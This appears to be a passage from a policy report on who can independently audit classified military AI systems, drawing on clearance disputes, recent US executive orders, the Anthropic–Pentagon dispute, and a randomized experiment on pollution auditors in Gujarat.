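During the flight, a partial coolant blockage had kept the sensor from reaching its intended temperature. Ground tests suggested that its sensitivity could vary by almost 10% over the affected range in one measurement band. The reviewers did not mention any of this. Godfrey wrote that such an omission in a journal article "might constitute research misconduct". He excused it because the few intended readers included people who already knew about the fault and the data were still usable, but he concluded that the review should have discussed it.

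Crawley had also asked why the reviewers analysed only part of the data, the same 17 seconds that TRW had used. Some critics thought another 11 seconds were usable and would have shown the software selecting a decoy. Godfrey's Air Force colleagues found about seven more usable seconds in the raw sensor data. In those seconds the software still favoured the warhead, according to Boeing's records, but the probability it gave to one of the decoys rose significantly towards the end. Godfrey thought the reviewers could have learned something from the extra data, but treated their choice as a matter of professional judgment.

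After the flight, TRW changed some of its predictions of how each object would look to the sensor, and blamed a faulty algorithm for the earlier versions. Godfrey found this mostly plausible, but wrote that only rerunning the simulations could have confirmed it, which neither he nor the reviewers did. He also called the reviewers' summary of the software's performance "overly generous", but noted that they listed the software's weaknesses immediately afterwards.

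Postol was wrong on at least one technical point, and his limited access helps explain why. He had argued that a signal-processing method in the review could not have found an oscillation in the warhead's signal, because the graphs showed none. But the official who redacted the draft had removed the scales from those graphs. A specialist with the full data found the oscillation and reproduced some of the reviewers' calculations. The episode supports the Pentagon's complaint about outsiders who accuse people after seeing only part of a document, but it also supports giving competent outsiders the full document.

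The under secretary who had ordered the investigation accepted its conclusions, and MIT's provost cleared both scientists, according to MIT News' *Department of Defense report finds no basis for research misconduct charges*. Postol told the student newspaper that Godfrey "basically verifies every allegation I have made" yet had somehow found no misconduct, according to The Tech's *Lincoln Lab Not Guilty of Fraud, DoD Says* (2007). Much of this disagreement comes from the definition of misconduct, which under federal policy means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and excludes honest error. A review can therefore omit something important without any misconduct by its authors. Godfrey was also examining two scientists' behaviour, and his instructions excluded the larger question of whether missile defence could work.

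He sided with MIT on the delay, finding that the Pentagon had ignored a federal requirement to start an investigation within a reasonable time, despite MIT's repeated requests. He also found that investigators did need the classified documents. The MIT committee thought the Pentagon had thereby accepted that such investigations were "essential" to MIT's contract, which would be a useful precedent. That reading seems optimistic, because the Pentagon accepted that someone should investigate but then chose the investigator itself. MIT could also cite a contractual duty to police research misconduct, which the nonprofit would not have.

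Godfrey, the Pentagon's investigator, may have done a better job than an MIT investigator would have. Claude Canizares, who had chaired the MIT committee, told The Tech that many of the people Godfrey interviewed would not have talked to MIT.

### What GAO did with its access

More than a dozen auditors from GAO, which has a legal right to information that MIT lacked, had already spent 18 months studying the flight test with outside consultants. In two reports in early 2002, they found that the contractors had disclosed the test's main results and limitations in writing, although words such as "excellent" could mislead readers. The auditors also discussed the sensor's problems, which the reviewers had left out.

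GAO's most useful observation was that the five scientists who did the review had neither processed the raw sensor data nor developed their own reference data. GAO concluded that they had therefore not definitely proved or disproved TRW's claim. But GAO did not run the analysis either. It described what others had done and gave no opinion on whether the software could tell warheads from decoys.

In 2005 a co-author of GAO's reports on the test accused the agency of suppressing evidence that the contractor had manipulated results, which GAO strongly denied. Outsiders cannot easily judge the dispute because much of the evidence is classified. Whoever was right, GAO used its legal access to produce a careful description of the test but did not independently answer the technical question. For a targeting model, the equivalent would be a report on the developer's tests by auditors who had never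 run the model.

### An ethics office without clearances

In January 2006 the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR), which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers, opened an inquiry into their role in the NSA's warrantless surveillance. Four Democrats in Congress had asked for it after the press revealed the programme. OPR's staff repeatedly requested access. On 9 May they learned that their requests had been denied, and the office closed the inquiry.

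Two senior officials said in Government Executive's *Investigators denied clearances for probe of eavesdropping program* that OPR's staff wanted only papers the Justice Department already held. Nobody would say publicly who had refused the clearances. Alberto Gonzales, the attorney general, whose own conduct was part of the inquiry, said sharing too many details could make the eavesdropping programme less effective. Michael Shaheen, who had run OPR for its first two decades, said his staff "never, ever was denied a clearance".

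Maurice Hinchey, one of the four Democrats, introduced a resolution asking the administration for documents about the refusal. The House Judiciary Committee recommended against it that June. In the committee's *House Report 109-528* (2006), the majority invoked need-to-know. It argued that OPR's job was to investigate lawyers' professional conduct, not to judge whether a Defense Department programme was constitutional. It also noted that the NSA's own inspector general was already reviewing parts of the programme, and that the documents Hinchey wanted might contain sensitive information about security and staff.

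Twelve Democrats dissented. They saw no evidence that OPR's lawyers were untrustworthy, and suspected that officials had refused access for political reasons. They wrote that the Justice Department should not be able to choose which ethics investigations it would cooperate with.

The majority had a point about jurisdiction, because OPR had told Hinchey it would look at whether the surveillance was legal, a broader question than whether lawyers had behaved properly. That would have justified limiting the inquiry, but refusing the clearances ended it. The majority also leaves out that the Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, had turned down a similar request in January because lawyers' advice on the surveillance fell under OPR's jurisdiction, and had forwarded it to OPR.

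Gonzales told senators in July 2006 that President Bush had personally made the decision. In November 2007, soon after Michael Mukasey replaced Gonzales, OPR's staff received their clearances and the office reopened the inquiry, after a delay of about 18 months. Unlike the nonprofit, OPR was part of the government, needed no facility clearance, and had an official mandate for the work, but its lack of compartmented access was enough to stop the inquiry.

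### The JASON contract

An agency can also give reviewers access and later stop using them. JASON is a group of a few dozen academic scientists, many with high-level clearances, who have advised the government since 1960, often through classified summer studies. In 2019 they worked under a Pentagon contract with MITRE, a nonprofit that runs several FFRDCs. That March, the Pentagon told MITRE to end the contract by the end of April.

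Officials said the department now needed one study instead of several, and that the change made economic sense. They did not accuse JASON's members of mishandling secrets. But other agencies also commissioned studies through the contract, so the Pentagon's decision threatened studies it was not paying for. It also put the members' access to secrets at risk, because they needed a government customer to keep it.

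JASON survived because another customer, the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, arranged to keep the group going. Congress then directed the Pentagon to engage it again through a different office. This is fairly good evidence that it helps to have sponsors in more than one department. It is weaker evidence on whether outsiders can examine a system against an agency's wishes, because JASON generally studies what agencies ask it to study.

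### The suspensions of April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed memoranda revoking the security clearances of Chris Krebs and Miles Taylor, two former officials who had become critics. Krebs had led the federal cybersecurity agency and vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Taylor had anonymously criticised the president while working at the Department of Homeland Security. Trump also suspended, pending a review, clearances held by people at organisations associated with the two men, reportedly including SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked, and the University of Pennsylvania, where Taylor had taught.

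SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it expected little effect on its business. Krebs resigned about a week later. Losing so few clearances could hurt the nonprofit much more, because its entire project would depend on a few cleared people. The memoranda also created a new risk that an auditor could lose access because of something a colleague in another department had said about an election.

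### Mark Zaid and the law firms

Lawyers brought the main lawsuits over the Trump administration's use of clearances. One of them, Mark Zaid, had held a clearance for more than two decades and represents intelligence whistleblowers, including the one whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. In a March 2025 memorandum, the administration told every agency to revoke his clearance, along with those of Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and others, according to *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026), a summary by the ACLU of D.C., one of the groups supporting Zaid.

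On 23 December 2025, Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the government had cancelled Zaid's clearance as retribution and without its usual process, and he issued a preliminary injunction restoring it. The order protected only Zaid, although the memorandum had also targeted 14 other people, according to PBS News' *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (2025). Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al* reports that the government said in January it would obey the order while it appealed, but did not rule out agencies revoking the clearance again for new reasons.

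Trump had also signed orders against law firms with connections to his political rivals. The orders suspended their lawyers' clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and officials, and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms. Some firms made deals with the administration. Four sued, and all won in district court, as States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026) recounts. Howell (2025), of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, wrote in *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* that no earlier president had issued such orders against a prominent law firm. Judge Richard Leon (2025), of the same court, struck down the whole order against WilmerHale as unconstitutional.

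On 2 March 2026 the Justice Department told the appeals court that it would drop its appeals in the law-firm cases. It reversed itself within a day, and the court let it continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. The department then concentrated on clearances, where *Egan* gave it the most support. Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal* reported that the department planned to argue that revoking the clearances of Zaid and the firms' lawyers was a legitimate exercise of presidential power.

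Three appeals judges heard the cases on 14 May 2026. Foretek (2026), in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, reported that the government's lawyer told them courts could not review the revocation of a clearance, even if the president had revoked it because of someone's race or religion or because they had refused to pay a $1 million bribe. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*, Judges Srinivasan and Pillard questioned how far such a power could extend. Judge Rao asked whether precedent left the court any room to decide the clearance dispute.

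After the argument, the Knight Institute's case page, *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026), still listed Zaid's appeal as awaiting a decision. The institute is a free-speech organisation that supports him. Both sets of appeals appear to have remained undecided in early December 2026.

A victory for Zaid and the firms would not have helped the investigators MIT proposed in 2003, because the MDA took no action against their clearances. An agency that wants to avoid a retaliation lawsuit can leave an auditor's clearance in place and deny access by finding that the auditor has no need-to-know.

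### Four powers over a review

These cases are a selection, so they cannot show how often agencies obstruct reviewers. The public knows about them because they involved a famous university, members of Congress and well-known lawyers, who could attract attention. Agencies also admit outside reviewers without dispute, and other reviewers may have given up quietly after a refusal. The cases are more useful for distinguishing the powers that an agency or the White House can use, of which there are at least four. Each case has an innocent explanation as well as a suspicious one.

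An agency can choose the reviewers. The missile-defence office took its five from an existing advisory group, and GAO said people might see them as "insiders". When MIT proposed its own candidates, the MDA refused them, and the Pentagon eventually picked a government scientist. An innocent explanation is that few people understood the subject and nearly all of them had worked for its only customer. Augustine made this point when he disclosed his own past connections. In 2003, the claim of state secrets also gave officials a legal reason to be careful about admitting anyone new.

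An agency can narrow the scope of a review. The head of the missile-defence office wrote that he had "narrowly defined" the 1998 review to give a program manager confidence in the software. When the Pentagon's criminal investigator asked the reviewers to check whether the software met all of its technical requirements, the office declined because it considered that a question about the whole system. Godfrey later thought the assignment might have been too narrow, but called it a management decision. It may have been ordinary good management, since five people could finish a limited task in about seven months. The House majority also defended the OPR refusal on grounds of scope, and officials may simply have wanted as few people as possible to know about a surveillance programme still in use.

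Delay can do nearly as much damage as refusal. By the time Godfrey started, companies had disappeared, witnesses had retired and lost their clearances, and one important participant had died. The command might replace its targeting model several times in 33 months, so an audit that late would examine a system no longer in use. A Pentagon spokesman told The Tech that negotiations over classified material had simply taken time. That is partly believable, since MIT had needed ten months to begin an inquiry it fully controlled. OPR's 18-month wait is harder to attribute to slow paperwork, because the president had decided the matter himself.

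Finally, officials can remove a reviewer who already has access. The Pentagon may have needed only one study from JASON in 2019. A president may also lose confidence in someone who holds secrets, and can act before anything leaks. That could explain the actions against Krebs and Taylor, whom Trump accused of misconduct in office. It is a weaker explanation for their colleagues at SentinelOne and the University of Pennsylvania, who lost access because of where they worked. It is weaker still for Zaid and the law firms, because the judges who examined the evidence in those cases found retaliation.

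## Who tests classified AI now, and who sponsors the testers?

In 1998 the missile-defence office commissioned a review of TRW's software, picked the reviewers and defined their task. Agencies that own classified AI now do much the same. Their testers are government staff, scientists at FFRDCs, contractors or employees of the company that made the model. All of them depend on someone in government who wants the system or the test.

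Most of the public argument in 2026 has been about a different kind of testing, in which the government secretly examines commercial models before companies release them. Those tests measure how good a model is at hacking, so the nonprofit would not learn from them how often the command's targeting system misreads an intelligence report, even if the system ran on one of the same models.

### The NSA's benchmark for commercial models

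President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Earlier that year, the AI company Anthropic had held back its model Claude Mythos because it was so good at finding unknown flaws in software. Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of AI models. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models.

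The same officials had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA, the White House's cyber and science advisers, and others in the Pentagon. The order does not define the term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The order also leaves unclear who should do the technical work of building the benchmark, and with what resources.

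The rest of the scheme is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The order rules out any compulsory licence. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that Trump refused to sign an earlier version, which would have allowed 90 days. The same article quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, as saying that companies can decline the program but "can't decline the label".

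The intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department had disagreed that spring over who should test models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The order settled most of the dispute in the NSA's favour and left Commerce with a consulting role.

One reason to choose the NSA is that it breaks into foreign networks and defends American military ones, so its staff can recognise a dangerous hacking tool. It also makes sense to keep the tests secret, because detailed tests of offensive skills could help attackers improve their own systems. But the NSA is also a customer. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) quotes its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, telling a conference in August, "We want access to all the models." By then the agency was already using versions of Mythos experimentally, to test the defences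 of US military networks and to assess how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agency that wants a company's best model for its own operations has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. Nothing public suggests that this has affected the NSA's judgment of any model, but outsiders could hardly tell, because they cannot see the benchmark.

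Two phrases in the order bear on whether outside auditors could get access. One is "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. These partners get early access to a covered model to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria for choosing them. A nonprofit could in principle become a partner if both the company and the government wanted it, but it would get early access only to a commercial product, not to the classified benchmark, let alone to a military system that used the product.

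The other phrase is in section 3(a), under which agencies share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order does not define a researcher or say when sharing is appropriate, and under section 5(c) it gives no one a legal right to anything in it. If an assessment is classified, a researcher would still need a clearance and a need-to-know to read it. Reading the government's results would also be weaker scrutiny than running a test. GAO's auditors were in roughly that position with the missile-defence flight test, which they could describe but did not reanalyse.

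### What outsiders know about the framework

In early August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but did not publish it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent edits in late July, according to Fortune (2026), which cites Politico. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that the companies won a promise that the government would not interfere with one kind of testing they do during development. The framework reportedly leaves out open models, which anyone can download and modify.

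On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to senior officials with questions about the process, including whether independent experts would take part in the benchmarking, in what capacity and under what legal authority. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days.

Protect Democracy, a legal group, sought the documents through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, which it filed on 1 September against two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments and describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government responded within two weeks with 132 pages. Marcus (2026) reproduced some of them, nearly all greyed out, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, and could learn little beyond the names of two officials involved. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September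 agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The secrecy therefore covers much more than the test questions. A hostile government might learn something useful from the benchmark's hacking tasks, but it would probably gain less from knowing whether universities can apply to take part.

### CAISSI's reduced position

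The government's civilian testers work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. Until recently, it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISSI tests commercial models under agreements with their developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

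In June the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments until they had implemented the new order, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an entry in an online tracker. The tracker counts all 40 or so evaluations as published, which is probably wrong because some covered models that the companies had never released.

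By November the centre was in a weak position. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings, while others think closer ties to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

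CAISSI still publishes guidance on how to test. On 24 November it released a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using an AI system, and asked for public comments by 22 February (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Outside auditors can therefore learn from the centre's methods even without knowing how any recent model performed under them.

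The centre is outside the Pentagon, so it is more independent of the command than any military office would be. But it needs the companies' consent to access their models, and Executive Order 14409 doesn't give it access to military systems. To examine the targeting system, it would have to ask the command, as the nonprofit would.

### Who writes the tests for systems that agencies use

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It covers the AI that military and intelligence agencies adopt. Its main aim is to expand and speed up that adoption, but section 2(c) also requires the systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and calls for rigorous testing.

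Section 5(f) gave the secretary of defense, acting through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to write and submit the standard test methods. The president's science adviser and the national cyber director review the methods before publication, which is to happen only "where appropriate" and at suitable levels of classification.

The departments that own most classified AI therefore write the rules for testing it. They know how they use the systems and which failures would matter most, so they would need to be involved anyway. A common method might also stop an individual commander from choosing an easy test. But the memorandum does not specify who will test a particular system or require the tester to be independent of the system's owner. It leaves rules on implementation and reporting to a separate policy and adds a classified annex,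 either of which could fill some of these gaps.

The memorandum's other provisions on testing are less definite. It calls for a test range for national security uses of AI, if Congress funds it, and a reserve of outside AI experts the government can call on. Under section 2(d), commanders and agency heads remain accountable for the lawful use of their systems. This gives commanders a reason to want good tests, but a bad result would also embarrass them.

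Congress had already given a similar task to a Pentagon team. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act requires the department to form the team from several of its offices, led by its chief digital and AI officer, according to Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), a summary of the text the House passed that December. The team must develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon already uses, along with guidelines for judging future ones. Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and wants defence agencies to run such tests, so it has an interest in reading the provision generously. Even on its reading, Pentagon officials would do the assessing, under an officer who is also responsible for spreading AI through the department.

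Section 6603 of the act also directs the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set testing standards in proportion to risk. A targeting system that draws on several agencies' reports could come under all of the Pentagon's framework, the intelligence standards and the methods required by NSPM-11. Section 224 is more promising for universities, because it lets the secretary of defense set up AI institutes at eligible host institutions, with test beds for evaluating systems before deployment. However, the secretary would sponsor the institutes and could presumably decide what they worked on.

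The Pentagon also has a test office that is separate from the people who buy or operate weapons. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 because it doubted the military services' reports on their own equipment. The services still run most of the tests, but the office approves the test plans for major programmes, evaluates the results and reports to both the secretary and Congress. By law, its director can see any Pentagon records the director considers necessary for the job, whereas for the nonprofit, the holder of the records decides which ones are necessary.

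In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, roughly half its previous size, and to stop using support contractors. Hegseth said a review had found redundant work that no law required. Toh and Ayoub (2026) are more critical in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center, a nonprofit law and policy institute. They write that the Pentagon has "sharply curtailed" its department-wide testing of major weapons and its work on civilian harm, just as it is buying much more AI. The office keeps its legal powers, but 46 people cannot look closely at many systems. The command's targeting software might not be on the office's list of major programmes.

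The problem extends to military data. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon itself can always get the information it needs from companies that treat their systems as proprietary. Their main example of a targeting tool is the Maven Smart System, which combines military data and AI tools to help the Army identify and choose targets. Several combatant commands now use it, and the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on it through 2029.

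### The four kinds of tester

These arrangements put the agency that owns a system in a strong position whichever kind of tester it uses.

| Tester | Who sponsors the clearance | Who usually pays | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house test staff | The agency that employs them | The same agency | Their superiors, or whoever controls the system |
| FFRDC scientists | The government body that sponsors the FFRDC | The sponsor, or another agency that orders a study | The sponsor, the agency that ordered the study, or whoever controls the system |
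| Paid contractors | The agency buying the test, or a cleared company working for it | That agency or company | The agency, by ending the contract or withdrawing need-to-know |
| The vendor's cleared staff | The agency buying the model, or a cleared company that supplies it | The agency, or the vendor as a cost of the sale | The agency, or a higher official who bars the vendor |

Government employees have the simplest position because their agency needs no facility clearance. Their independence depends mostly on whom they work for. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, has built its own environment of specialised AI chips for testing models, according to Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says*. Its testers can work close to the real systems, with few of the delays an outsider would face, but they ultimately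 report to the director who wants to use the models. The operational test office has more distance from the systems it evaluates, but it still answers to the secretary who cut its staff.

Federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) are the closest thing to a university auditor with lasting access. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules, an agency can sponsor one to meet a long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. A university, another nonprofit or a company runs the centre under a written agreement of up to five years. The sponsor can renew the agreement after reviewing its need for the centre and the centre's performance. The sponsor also supplies most of the work, decides whether the centre may work for other agencies, and obtains the clearances the centre needs.

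In return for this dependence, an FFRDC gets more access to government and company data than an ordinary contractor. The rules require it to be objective and free of conflicts of interest, and it may not use its privileged access to compete with private companies. An FFRDC therefore has no rival product to sell, and it is unlikely to be closed over one unwelcome report. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are also FFRDCs, so one with no Pentagon sponsor could test a Pentagon system if both departments agreed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) includes a plan to use FFRDCs as assessors.

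But the sponsor still has a great deal of influence, especially over which questions an FFRDC studies, as in the 1998 review of TRW's software. A customer can also stop ordering studies, as the Pentagon did with JASON in 2019.

Contractors have less protection. The government can usually end a contract for its own convenience, without accusing the contractor of wrongdoing. A firm that earns most of its income from one agency will probably think about the next contract when it writes up the current test. Still, a contractor with many customers may be freer to report bad news than a civil servant whose superior bought the system.

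The vendor's own engineers may be the most capable testers, because they can often examine a model's internal workings and may recognise a fault from earlier versions. But they are judging their employer's product. Toh and Ayoub note that industry leaders have gained more influence over government policy on testing and oversight of technologies in which they have a financial stake. Vendors also depend on an agency's goodwill for more than access, as Anthropic found in 2026.

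### How Anthropic lost its place at the Pentagon

The military began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to an appeals court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon also certified Claude for use on its classified systems.

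Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post about the later court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

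On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordering every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and barring defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these measures. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, observes that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but instead used a rarely invoked security statute.

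Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. A judge in San Francisco blocked one designation in March and found it unlawful in August, calling the government's evidence "slim". The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the same court upheld that designation 2–1. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for considering Claude's continued use a national security risk.

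Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, Law360 reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

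The government did all this by acting against Anthropic's products and contracts, without needing to find any of its employees untrustworthy. Once a command removes Claude from a system, Anthropic's engineers have no obvious need to see that system, even if they hold clearances. If the company had no other classified work, DCSA could also end its facility clearance administratively, under the same provision that threatens the nonprofit.

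The break was never complete, though, because some officials still wanted Anthropic's technology. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos in April despite the blacklist, and Defense One later described special exceptions for the agency. Parts of the NSA then temporarily lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls. An auditor testing a system built around that model could have lost access to the system because of a dispute it had no part in.

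NSPM-11 has since made such breaks general policy. Section 3(b) directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of these policies is that no company should be able to disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements", but must report each one to the White House. A barred vendor could therefore still help test its model while an agency head's exception was in force.

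The Pentagon had a serious argument that a commander who relies on a model in combat needs to know its supplier will not switch it off or change its behaviour. Two appeals judges accepted that Claude posed a risk of this general kind. The dispute was also about permitted uses, so it is not evidence that the Pentagon punishes vendors for reporting faults, but it does show how much a vendor can lose by refusing an important customer. Anthropic could afford to litigate in two courts for most of a year, but a nonprofit with twelve staff could not.

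### Audits without the owner's sponsorship

There is no well-known case of a university or nonprofit auditing a classified AI system without its owner's sponsorship. Such audits may have happened without becoming public, because their findings would probably be classified too. The Pentagon keeps even its inventories of AI systems secret, according to Toh and Ayoub. MIT's failed attempt to investigate the missile-defence review may still be the closest public example, and it concerned software from the 1990s.

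Universities that work on classified military technology do so for a sponsor. Nonprofits without a sponsor have to study classified AI from the outside. Toh and Ayoub used procurement data, public records and interviews to work out what the Pentagon was buying and from which companies. They could show that spending on targeting systems had grown, but they could not measure how often those systems picked the wrong target.

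## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Most people who test classified AI work for the agency that owns the system or depend on it for money. This may make their reports too favourable, as critics assume, but testers also have professional standards, and an agency may want to know the truth. No public experiment on classified AI settles the question, but economists have run one on pollution auditors in India, and others have studied a similar conflict of interest in credit ratings.

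### How factories in Gujarat chose their auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit yearly audits to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own audit firm. The firm's staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, take air and water samples, and report the readings.

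The scheme had rules to keep auditors honest. Audit teams had to have scientific qualifications and be recertified every two years, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, the factories, the auditors and the regulator all told the economists that the audits were unreliable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but proper sampling at a textile factory, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

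### What the experiment changed

The economists worked with the regulator during 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 factories subject to this kind of audit in two regions. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240, the control group, under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

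Near the end, the colleges repeated the auditors' checks at a sample of control factories, without warning the auditors, so that the economists could measure how inaccurate the ordinary audits were. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 93% of control factories were within the legal limit, while the repeat checks found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. The auditors seem to have invented numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

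Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in control auditors' reports than in the checks. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Smoke readings still clustered suspiciously below the limit, which shows that some false reporting continued.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a factory in the new system than at one in the old. The same firms behaved differently under different incentives, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result.

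Factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution in the treatment group was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than in the control group. Part of this difference comes from several very dirty control factories, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was small.

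### Which change made the difference?

The experiment doesn't show how much each part mattered, because every factory in the treatment group got the whole package. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and some parts would probably have failed alone. For example, paying auditors from a central fund would do little if factories could still choose lenient ones, and auditors nobody checked could collect the higher fee and still invent readings.

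The evidence about individual parts of the treatment is weaker. Treatment auditors reported pollution about 0.26 standard deviations higher when accuracy pay began in the second year, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors in the control group also became more accurate shortly after the colleges checked one of their factories. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

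An independent sponsor for AI auditors would change who requests the clearance and perhaps who pays. The Gujarat results are good evidence for combining this change with repeat checks, but they do not show what the change would achieve without those checks.

### Credit ratings and company accounts

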